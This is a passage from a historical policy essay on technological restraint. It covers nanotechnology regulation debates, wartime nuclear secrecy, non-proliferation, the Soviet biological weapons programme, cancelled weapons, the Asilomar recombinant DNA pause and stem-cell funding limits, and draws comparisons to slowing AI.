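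A ban on selling untested particles would not have delayed an assembler. Only the demand about molecular manufacturing is relevant to buying time, and it got much less attention. It was also conditional, which made it closer to a moratorium than to relinquishment, but the group did not say how anyone would decide that society understood the subject well enough. One supporter of the moratorium told the *New York Times* that the call "gets people's attention", which Reynolds took as an admission of its main purpose.

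### Prohibition or global regulation

Reynolds, a law professor, thought prohibition would fail for four reasons. Two resembled Drexler's objections to a worldwide ban. Lawmakers would struggle to define the forbidden work, and researchers could easily hide it, since they used computers and microscopes that some laboratories built for themselves. Officials would also have to approve any project near the forbidden area, which would slow legitimate science. And the ban would have to be perfect, he argued, because even if it stopped 99.999% of the work, a few secret state projects could give those states a monopoly.

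His last argument depends on a small secret project being able to build an assembler, which now looks much less likely than it did in 2003. Researchers have had the same cheap microscopes for decades, with no ban to hinder them, and have not built one. A leaky ban on a technology this difficult might therefore have gained a good deal of time, but the difficulty would also have made the ban largely unnecessary.

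Reynolds also considered limiting the research to secret military programs. He could see why a government might want this, because steamships and repeating rifles had once given Western powers enormous advantages over everyone else. But he preferred open civilian research with light regulation, relying heavily on professional standards because he thought colleagues would notice misconduct that officials missed.

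The sociologist James Hughes thought professional standards were only a start. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), he agreed with Joy about the danger and with Joy's critics that nobody would accept a ban on technologies with so many good uses. A ban would also stop research on defences. He proposed international agencies with the right to inspect laboratories, backed by economic sanctions and, if necessary, military force. For nanotechnology, these agencies might use satellites to look for heat, as Freitas had suggested, and require factories to run on sealed software that blocks dangerous products. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, who ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, also wrote that the risks might require international regulation.

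Hughes dismissed relinquishment as quixotic but conceded that his own plan might sound equally so. Governments had refused intrusive inspections for nuclear and biological weapons, and he was asking them to accept more intrusive ones for a technology that did not exist. He wanted the agencies in place before the threat appeared, when they would be most useful but governments would have the least reason to fund them.

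### What governments did

Governments mostly regulated and paid for ordinary nanotechnology. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported to the British government that they had found no evidence in peer-reviewed research that molecular manufacturing was possible, and no interest in it from mainstream science or industry. According to Open Philanthropy, only two pages of their report discuss related ideas. The academies were more concerned about loose nanoparticles, and recommended against releasing them to clean up pollution until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. This recommendation addressed a worry similar to one of the ETC Group's, but fell well short of the moratorium the group wanted.

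The US Congress passed a law in late 2003 that authorised nearly $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. Congress also ordered two studies by the National Academies. One was to consider whether the country needed standards for, among other things, self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The other was to determine whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, could be used for manufacturing. In an earlier version of the bill, this second study was about molecular manufacturing itself.

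The academies' 2006 review included four pages on the feasibility of Drexler's proposals. Its committee found them hard to judge because they fell outside both ordinary science, which seeks new knowledge, and ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect his theory to practice. Neither the American review nor the British one called for holding the work back.

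### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

The most prominent scientific attack on assemblers came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. *Molecular assembler*, an encyclopedia article, summarises his two main objections, which he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

Smalley argued that a chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms as well as the one being moved, so an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control them all. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would be sticky too, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off in the right place.

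Drexler and several colleagues replied in 2001 that assemblers would not need such fingers. An enzyme's shape brings molecules together at the right angle to react, without gripping every atom. An assembler could likewise hold a reactive molecule by one end and press the other against the workpiece. It would let go if the molecule's bond to the workpiece was stronger than its bond to the assembler.

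In a published exchange of letters in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. He argued that assemblers would share these limits if they worked like enzymes, and that otherwise Drexler had to say what chemistry they would use. Drexler replied that many reactions need neither enzymes nor water, and that machines could guide them mechanically. Smalley also complained that Drexler had frightened children with stories of self-copying robots.

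None of the specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled the matter. Smalley's objections are strongest against a machine that can put any atom anywhere. Drexler had come close to promising such a machine in 1986, when he wrote that assemblers would build almost anything the laws of nature allow. But he told Open Philanthropy that his later proposal included no universal assembler. A factory that relies on a few well-chosen reactions needs each of them to work, and researchers can test them one at a time.

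### The laboratory today

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues performed one such test in the 2026 experiment described earlier, when they placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. The researchers inverted this arrangement by mounting the silicon workpiece on the microscope's moving part and pressing it against tool molecules standing on the surface opposite. A tool molecule bonds to the silicon and leaves its carbon behind. This answers the sticky fingers objection for one reaction at very low temperature, but it does not show that a machine could do the same quickly, at room temperature, or with many kinds of molecule. Freitas's smallest replicator would have about four million times as many atoms as their largest pattern.

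The inverted method comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a private Canadian company linked to a printer of banknotes and passports. Most other groups that work with single atoms aim to make different products. Silicon Quantum Computing, an Australian company with government and private backing, places phosphorus atoms in silicon to make quantum processors. Zyvex Labs in Texas, which has received money from US defence and energy agencies, removes chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon to make extremely fine patterns.

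Other researchers take what specialists call the soft route, building with DNA or proteins that fold themselves into shape. Much of the funding for this work comes from medical and biological research. Drexler prefers this route and hopes to use soft machines to make harder ones. Richard Jones, a physicist who also considers soft approaches more promising, doubts that they will lead to the hard machines Drexler wants.

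All this work could contribute to an assembler, but its funders mostly want chips, medicines or basic science, and they can stop paying for it once they have those.

### Why the technology has not arrived

Joy's 20 years ended in 2020. People have offered several explanations for the absence of assemblers, and the evidence for them overlaps.

Jones told Open Philanthropy that the main reason was the difficulty of the science. The pace of laboratory work supports him. In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which rested on a cold metal surface without forming ordinary chemical bonds. More than 35 years later, bonding 18 carbon atoms in chosen places is still an achievement. Jones also argued that ordinary nanoscience tests many of Drexler's assumptions, so the field has learned about them even without its own programme. Reynolds notes that Japan's trade ministry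 was already putting $200 million into nanotechnology in the early 1990s. It may have spent little of this on anything like an assembler.

Lack of funding is also a plausible explanation for the absence of an assembler. In 2015 the US National Nanotechnology Initiative had a budget of more than $1.5 billion, but there was no focused programme anywhere aimed at atomically precise manufacturing. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. That is $15 million a year, or about 1% of the initiative's annual budget. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous or transformative version might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three specialists interviewed expected it to take longer. Neither the investment nor the agreement has materialised, so the absence of an assembler does not refute Drexler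 and Phoenix's estimate.

The money went largely to materials, electronics and medicine, which promised products sooner. Even organisations that began with assemblers moved in this direction. James Von Ehr founded Zyvex in 1997 to build an assembler, but the company later sold materials and instruments. According to *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, the Foresight Institute took part from 2005 in international standards work whose four groups dealt with terminology, measurement, safety and materials.

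Drexler blamed the slow progress on a lack of scientific agreement about whether the technology was feasible and how to develop it. Few young scientists would risk a career on an idea that a Nobel laureate and the Royal Society had dismissed. Warnings about grey goo, self-replicating machines that consume the biosphere, probably made this worse, because researchers who wanted public money for better materials had good reason to avoid being associated with it. If so, the warnings slowed nanotechnology by damaging its reputation, without any of the policies that Joy or Freitas wanted. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and reputation cannot be the whole explanation, because a government that believed it could soon have a decisive weapon would not have cared what chemists thought.

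Deliberate restraint is the weakest explanation for molecular nanotechnology's slow progress. Before he published, Drexler briefly kept quiet for fear of the consequences, until he realised that others would have the same idea. Hughes judged that Joy's essay had little effect on policy. No major government banned research on assemblers, and the physicists' doubts that Joy described came years before his essay.

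Technical difficulty was therefore probably the main cause of the delay, and too little money and a bad reputation added to it. I don't think anyone can say how much they added, because so few people have attempted the project. But the delay is poor evidence that people can restrain a dangerous technology, because governments gave up almost nothing and did not have to stop anyone who was close to succeeding.

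### Whether to support or slow the field

Open Philanthropy could have funded research on atomically precise manufacturing, work on policy, or an attempt to establish whether the technology was feasible. The organization was very unsure whether faster progress would be good, and thought it important to weigh the risks against the benefits before funding anything that would speed up the field. It also expected policy research to achieve little while scientists disagreed about what was possible.

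It could wait because it expected to have warning. The specialists it consulted thought sudden dangerous progress was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless it came from a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was. A funder could therefore monitor progress cheaply and pay for more safety work as the technology came closer.

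Finding out whether the technology is feasible may speed up its development, even though it looks like the most cautious of these options. If Drexler is right that disagreement holds the field back, a convincing positive answer would help governments prepare but would also attract the money and talent that have been missing. Someone who wants to delay nanotechnology might therefore prefer to leave the question open, although governments would then have less time to prepare if a secret project answered it first.

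Open Philanthropy interviewed the specialists more than a decade ago, when people expected the speed of progress to depend on human researchers. If AI greatly speeds up the design of molecular machines, watching the laboratories will give less warning than the specialists assumed.

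## Weapons that states gave up, and weapons they built in secret

Restraint on nanotechnology has never been seriously tested, because nobody was close to building an assembler. Weapons are a harder test of restraint, since a state that keeps developing them while its rivals stop may gain a decisive advantage.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that if an atom released two neutrons when struck by one, each could strike another atom, and the reaction would grow explosively. Two years later he suggested that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart used the physicists' letters and recollections to reconstruct what happened next.

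In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that scientists in Europe had discovered the fission (splitting) of uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

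Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was doing similar experiments, and said he might send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they agreed to delay their papers, and Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a fuller plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival American group promised to cooperate, and Niels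 Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

Joliot refused. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. His group might also lose the funding it needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. A mistaken news report had led the French to think that the rival American group had already announced the crucial result.

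In April Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the paper may have prompted Soviet scientists to do the same.

The plan had lasted about three weeks. It needed the consent of every leading group, so one refusal defeated it. Success might have delayed the first government programmes by months, but probably not years, because German scientists already knew about fission and could have repeated the French experiments.

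### What the graphite secret cost Germany

American physicists tried again to withhold results in 1940. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. That spring, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant graphite might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request.

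In June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists then decided which ones to withhold. Authors could still show sensitive papers to selected colleagues, and Breit promised to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks, American physicists had stopped publishing important work on fission, without any order from the government.

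This plan succeeded partly because France was collapsing and few physicists still doubted the danger. Breit also held a position at the National Academy of Sciences and needed to persuade only a few editors. He was too late to stop one important paper, in which two physicists at Berkeley described the first step towards making plutonium.

Weart thought that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), the German programme then had to rely on heavy water from Norway, and Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply. Fermi's measurement might have shown the Germans that pure carbon would work.

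*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives good reasons to doubt this story. Bothe overestimated the absorption by only about a fifth, and his graphite really was unsuitable. Its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 for the American graphite used in the first reactor. The Americans had found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940, and its steelmakers were desperate for coke of any kind.

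Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the programme in 1942, but judged that producing purer carbon was practically impossible. The Germans had worked out much of what they would have learned from Fermi's paper, and still could not use it. Secrecy therefore probably did little to slow them, though it may have done more to slow Soviet scientists, who also overlooked carbon at first.

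### International control after 1945

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own bomb, wanted the United States to disarm first.

According to Lumen Learning's *Nuclear Proliferation*, the American plan had wide support, but the Soviet Union intended to veto it in the United Nations Security Council. Each country's plan required the other to take a large risk. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its laboratories while only the United States had the bomb and knew how to build it. The Soviet plan required the Americans to give up their advantage before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

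President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, launched in 1953, offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology and led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. It also trained thousands of foreign scientists, many of whom later worked on secret weapons programmes at home.

### Countries that stopped short of the bomb

Efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries have been much more successful. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one, and ten that acquired usable weapons. Another published summary of the paper gives 16 launched programmes. Nine of the ten countries still have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs.

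This record looks more or less impressive depending on what counts as a programme. About two-thirds of the countries that explored nuclear weapons never got a bomb, but of the 17 that launched a programme, ten succeeded. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023) describes more than thirty states as having initiated programmes, which makes abandonment look more common, but many of those states may have given up little more than a study.

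Forecasts from the time are better evidence that something held these countries back. In 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Only China and Israel had them by then. India and South Africa built them later. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did, although Sweden ran a weapons programme from 1945 until 1972.

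The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not achieve this by itself. At first its verification was weak, and several countries with active programmes refused to join. An excerpt from the same essay, republished by Bunk, gives more weight to what governments did after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The United States renewed its promises to defend allies that stayed non-nuclear, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own alliance. Suppliers agreed on which exports required inspections, and the atomic energy agency hired more skilled staff. The US Central Intelligence Agency had predicted that ten more countries could go nuclear, but only three did.

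Some countries stopped for domestic reasons. Argentina and Brazil gave up their presumed programmes after civilians replaced military rulers, as Scheinman (2021) notes.

Ukraine's experience may make such bargains harder in future. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, but not operational control of it. In 1994 it agreed to hand the weapons over to Russia in return for security assurances (Hogklint 2025, *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance*). Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine might never have been able to turn the stockpile into a working deterrent, but other governments may still conclude that such assurances are worth little.

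The countries with the largest arsenals kept their weapons throughout and benefited from stopping others from acquiring them. Non-proliferation therefore shows that leading states can hold back followers for decades, but it is much weaker evidence that they would restrain themselves.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons but deliberately left states free to develop and stockpile them, as Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) explains. The Soviet Union began its programme in about 1928. By the late 1960s it had weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox, but the work had stagnated. The military command considered ending the programme, partly because nuclear weapons seemed far more useful.

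In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons altogether. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* describes how the two countries removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site inspections from the British draft. Both signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

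Soviet leaders signed in bad faith, months after approving a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971.

The best-known explanation of the decision is in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The official records remain secret, so Zilinskas relied partly on interviews with scientists who had worked in the programme. None of them had been senior enough to attend the decisive meetings, which makes his account of the motives less certain than his account of the work.

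Zilinskas gives the leading role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering and apparently thought the army was the surest way to get it. According to one story, he said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that Ovchinnikov did most to win the leadership over. His main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the old programme and wanted to save it.

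Both men could argue that the Americans were still making biological weapons in secret. Security officers told Soviet weapons scientists the same thing. The US government had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological weapons. Even after Nixon's announcement, a double agent reported that the American programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

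Leitenberg found nothing in later Soviet documents to show whether the deception affected the decision. But according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the history he wrote with Zilinskas concludes that Soviet officials expanded anthrax production at least partly because they falsely believed the Americans were doing so. Inspections might have corrected this belief, but they might not have stopped the programme, because senior intelligence officials probably knew the truth and Ovchinnikov wanted the programme for his own reasons.

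Much of the new work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The whole programme had 40 to 50 facilities, and its reserve factories could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. Scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses hardier and more infectious, and plague more resistant to antibiotics.

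They also continued to develop smallpox as a weapon after the World Health Organization declared the natural disease eradicated in 1980. The success of a peaceful agreement had made the secret weapon more valuable because, as Chas (2022) points out, many governments had stopped vaccinating, so more people would have been vulnerable to an attack.

An accident nearly exposed the programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave other countries no right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

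American and British officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev as many as 15 times to close it. He repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992 and promised to end the programme. Russia agreed that year to let Western officials visit its military laboratories, but talks on access had failed by 1996. Three of the laboratories remain closed to outsiders, and Russia under Vladimir Putin has gone back to denying that the offensive programme ever existed.

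The Soviet Union gained less from two decades of cheating than its planners had hoped. In 1990 its stockpiles still held only ordinary strains, and its delivery systems could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. A secret weapon also cannot deter anyone. The United States let a less scrupulous rival take the lead when it gave up these weapons, but it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up its only means of defence would have much more to fear from a rival that cheated.

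### Weapons that nobody built

Few people know about the weapons that governments considered and dropped. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, began collecting such cases and described some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). His list had about 160 candidates, though he cautioned that many needed much more study.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. They did so even though an attempt to ban them by treaty failed, according to *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a longer version of the essay. The United States tried to control the weather during the Vietnam War, and treaties later ended such programmes. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

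Maas argues that people remember new weapons and broken treaties, while cancelled projects become footnotes or leave no public record, so people underestimate how often restraint succeeds. When they learn of a cancelled weapon, they may assume it could never have worked. He thinks restraint has succeeded more often than one would expect if states simply pursued their own interests.

But many cancelled weapons were useless or too expensive. Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, for example, would have been a thousand times as powerful as a 10-megaton bomb but would have destroyed only about a hundred times the area, because the radius of destruction grows roughly with the cube root of a bomb's power. A thousand of the smaller bombs could destroy about ten times as much area as Teller's, and an air force could aim them at separate targets. The government already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it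 gave up little by rejecting his design.

Some of the civilian cases have the same weakness. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Batteries at the time stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, which seems a more likely reason.

These two errors bias estimates of restraint in opposite directions. Suppose governments consider 100 dangerous technologies, build 40 and drop 60, but historians learn of only 15 that were dropped. Governments then seem to have shown restraint in 15 of 55 known cases, or 27%, when the true figure is 60%. Now suppose that 50 of the 60 dropped technologies would have been useless. Governments then gave up only 10 of the 50 technologies worth having, or 20%. To judge how often governments show restraint, historians need to know why governments abandoned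 weapons as well as how many they abandoned.

Maas accepts that the motives are hard to separate. He finds that governments sometimes dropped a project because they thought it would fail or cost too much, and sometimes because of political infighting. In a few cases they seem to have acted out of concern about the risks, their treaty commitments or public opinion. These cases are the most useful precedents for slowing a technology that works.

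### Why some restraint held

The table compares what each group stood to lose by holding back, whether others could notice cheating, and what the group received in return.

| Case | Value of what they gave up | Could others notice cheating? | What they received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | Credit and funding | Yes, immediately | A promise of credit later | Failed in about three weeks |
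| American fission results, 1940 | Credit | Yes, immediately | Credit later, and protection from a clear enemy | Held until the government took over |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A decisive weapon | Only with intrusive inspections | Rivals' promises | Never began |
| Nuclear weapons in most other countries | High for some | Often, once inspections improved | Protection, trade and aid | Mostly held for decades |
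| American biological weapons, from 1969 | Low, given its nuclear weapons | Hardly | Rivals' promises | Held |
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1972 | High, in the view of their supporters | Hardly | Rivals' promises | Failed from the start |
| Radiological weapons | Low | Hardly | Nothing | Held |

Governments kept to unverifiable limits on weapons when they had little use for them. To give up a valuable weapon, they usually needed something in return, and stronger countries had to be able to detect and punish cheating. Detection was not enough in Joliot's case, because everyone could see that he had published but nobody could do anything about it.

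No two leading rivals in these cases gave up a weapon that both expected to be decisive. The Baruch Plan proposed this and failed. The plan is the closest comparison for a halt to AI by the United States and China if both governments expect AI to decide which of them is stronger. The comparison is less close if both fear that AI could destroy everyone, as in two of Grace's games.

The rules against the spread of nuclear weapons were weak until India's test alarmed governments into strengthening them. This supports Nielsen's view that imperfect bans can be worth having.

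AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations of what governments can do about AI. Maas, who is also cautious, thinks countries have found it easier to give up a technology on their own when its development was long and uncertain, it brought no profit along the way, one institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. He finds these features weaker or missing in AI. Unlike a state with a half-built bomb, AI companies can earn money from each model while they develop the next, so restraint costs them revenue long before anyone builds superintelligence.

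## Research that scientists or funders put on hold

Governments often gave up weapons they had little use for, so cancelled weapons are weak evidence that people will hold back from a technology they want. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, looks for clearer cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies only if someone had reason to expect substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. Their reasons can be risks to other people, ethical objections, or even risks they do not believe in themselves. For each case, the researchers record how much value the person gave up and what made them do it.

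Some candidates come from civilian research, where scientists have halted their own experiments and funders have refused to pay for work that scientists were eager to do. Most of these scientists publish their results, so it is easier than with weapons research to find out what they did with the extra time and whether the work moved elsewhere.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to DNA from bacteria. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist on Long Island, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and phoned Berg to object. Molecular biologists did much of their work with *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and Pollack worried about what would happen if it picked up the virus's genes. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed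 the work. Fredrickson, who headed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it wrote the rules that followed, recounts these events from the records in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

Joining DNA soon became much easier. In 1972 researchers in California found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends where it cuts DNA, and that these ends attach to any other DNA cut the same way. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described what the enzyme could do, and someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg.

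In July 1974, Berg's committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off only two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to other viral DNA or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The committee also asked scientists to think carefully before adding animal DNA to plasmids, but did not ask them to stop.

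Some scientists protested. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, thought the letter was pompous and believed it would ban research he had done for years. Part of the reason for this belief was that a journal had dropped a word from the letter. But everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

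### The Asilomar meeting

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. The experiments they had stopped were the ones most likely to show how dangerous the work was, a problem that can arise in any pause on experiments. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalled that they had little data for a scientific judgment.

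Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. One working group had also estimated the chance that K-12 would become dangerous, but Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to absorb the calculations.

The most useful idea was biological containment, which meant working with microbes too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, urged his colleagues to adopt it. That night a group of specialists designed a safer virus on paper.

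The next evening, lawyers explained to the scientists how courts might hold them liable for accidents and how government agencies might take over setting the rules. This made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement themselves. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume the research with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the work to restart without such detailed restrictions. The following day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

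### What the pause achieved

The halt had lasted about seven months, but strict rules remained for nearly four more years. The guidelines that NIH issued in July 1976 set a level of physical containment for each type of experiment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and exit showers (P4). Many experiments also required weakened bacteria. At the middle of three levels, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Drexler later proposed a synthetic vitamin for replicators for the same purpose. Congress considered laws but passed none. NIH could still enforce its guidelines because it funded most of the research.

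Scientists learned most of what they wanted to know about the danger after they had resumed the research. Scientists at a 1977 meeting concluded that E. coli K-12 was unlikely to become a dangerous germ, and the rules became much looser at the end of 1978. Berg wrote that by 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health.

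The pause therefore gave scientists time to agree on how to study the danger safely, but hardly any time to study it. The danger turned out to be very small, so nobody can credit the scientists with preventing a disaster. They gave up little, because the pause was short and covered only two kinds of experiment. The later rules burdened researchers more, especially those who needed space in one of the few high-containment laboratories. Starting with strict rules and relaxing them as evidence comes in is sensible, provided that people can survive the first accident.

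There is no sign that the work moved to countries with laxer rules. The scientists who wanted the pause were leaders of a small field, and they expected the pause to end soon. Berg thought they accepted inconvenient rules because they wanted their science to move forward and did not want others to write the rules.

But outsiders could see only the work that scientists did openly. At the end of the meeting, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. By then Soviet leaders had approved the secret expansion of their biological weapons programme, which came to include genetic engineering. The organisers had left biological warfare off the agenda. Berg defended this choice by saying that such uses were still far in the future.

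### Asilomar fifty years later

In 2025 scientists and historians returned to Asilomar to reconsider the original meeting. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Luis Campos, the historian who led the planning, said that some people remember the original meeting as a model of responsible self-government, while others think it disrupted research for no good reason or consider it elitist.

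There is evidence for all three. The scientists raised the alarm about their own work and stopped despite strong incentives to continue. The danger they feared was largely imaginary. Berg chose the guests, nearly all of them molecular biologists. In an open letter, the group Science for the People unsuccessfully asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who spoke at the 1975 meeting, recalled that worry about the dangers had prompted it, but that most of the scientists there were excited to get on with their experiments (WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*).

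Berg believed the meeting had won the public's trust, but an anniversary essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of human genetic engineering, attributes later distrust to scientific self-regulation. Both may be right, since people can welcome scientists' caution once and still resent scientists making all the rules afterwards.

*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between governments, took effect a month after the Asilomar meeting, which individual scientists organised. The scientists' pause held although they had no power to inspect anyone, while the Soviet Union was already violating the treaty. But the scientists were asking for much less than the governments were, and could offer a quick return to work.

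Even Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would settle newer disputes, such as the one about embryonic stem cells. He thought too many people now had money at stake, or moral beliefs they would not compromise on.

### The limits on stem-cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells for the first time. Scientists hoped to use them to treat disease, but obtaining them meant destroying human embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cell lines already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money.

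Bush's objection was ethical, but his decision is a good test of what happens when a large funder withdraws and others do not, because it surprised scientists and affected one field in one country. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) compared that field with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields had breakthroughs in the United States in the same year, and scientists considered them about equally important. The policy did not restrict RNA interference, and researchers could not easily switch between the two fields.

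Furman and colleagues took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, then counted the later papers that cited them. In simplified form, they tracked this ratio:

(US papers ÷ foreign papers on stem cells) / (US papers ÷ foreign papers on RNA interference)

Dividing the stem-cell figures by those for RNA interference removes changes that affected both fields, such as the growth of science in Asia. If the ratio falls from 1 to 0.6, American stem-cell research is 40% below the level expected from RNA interference research.

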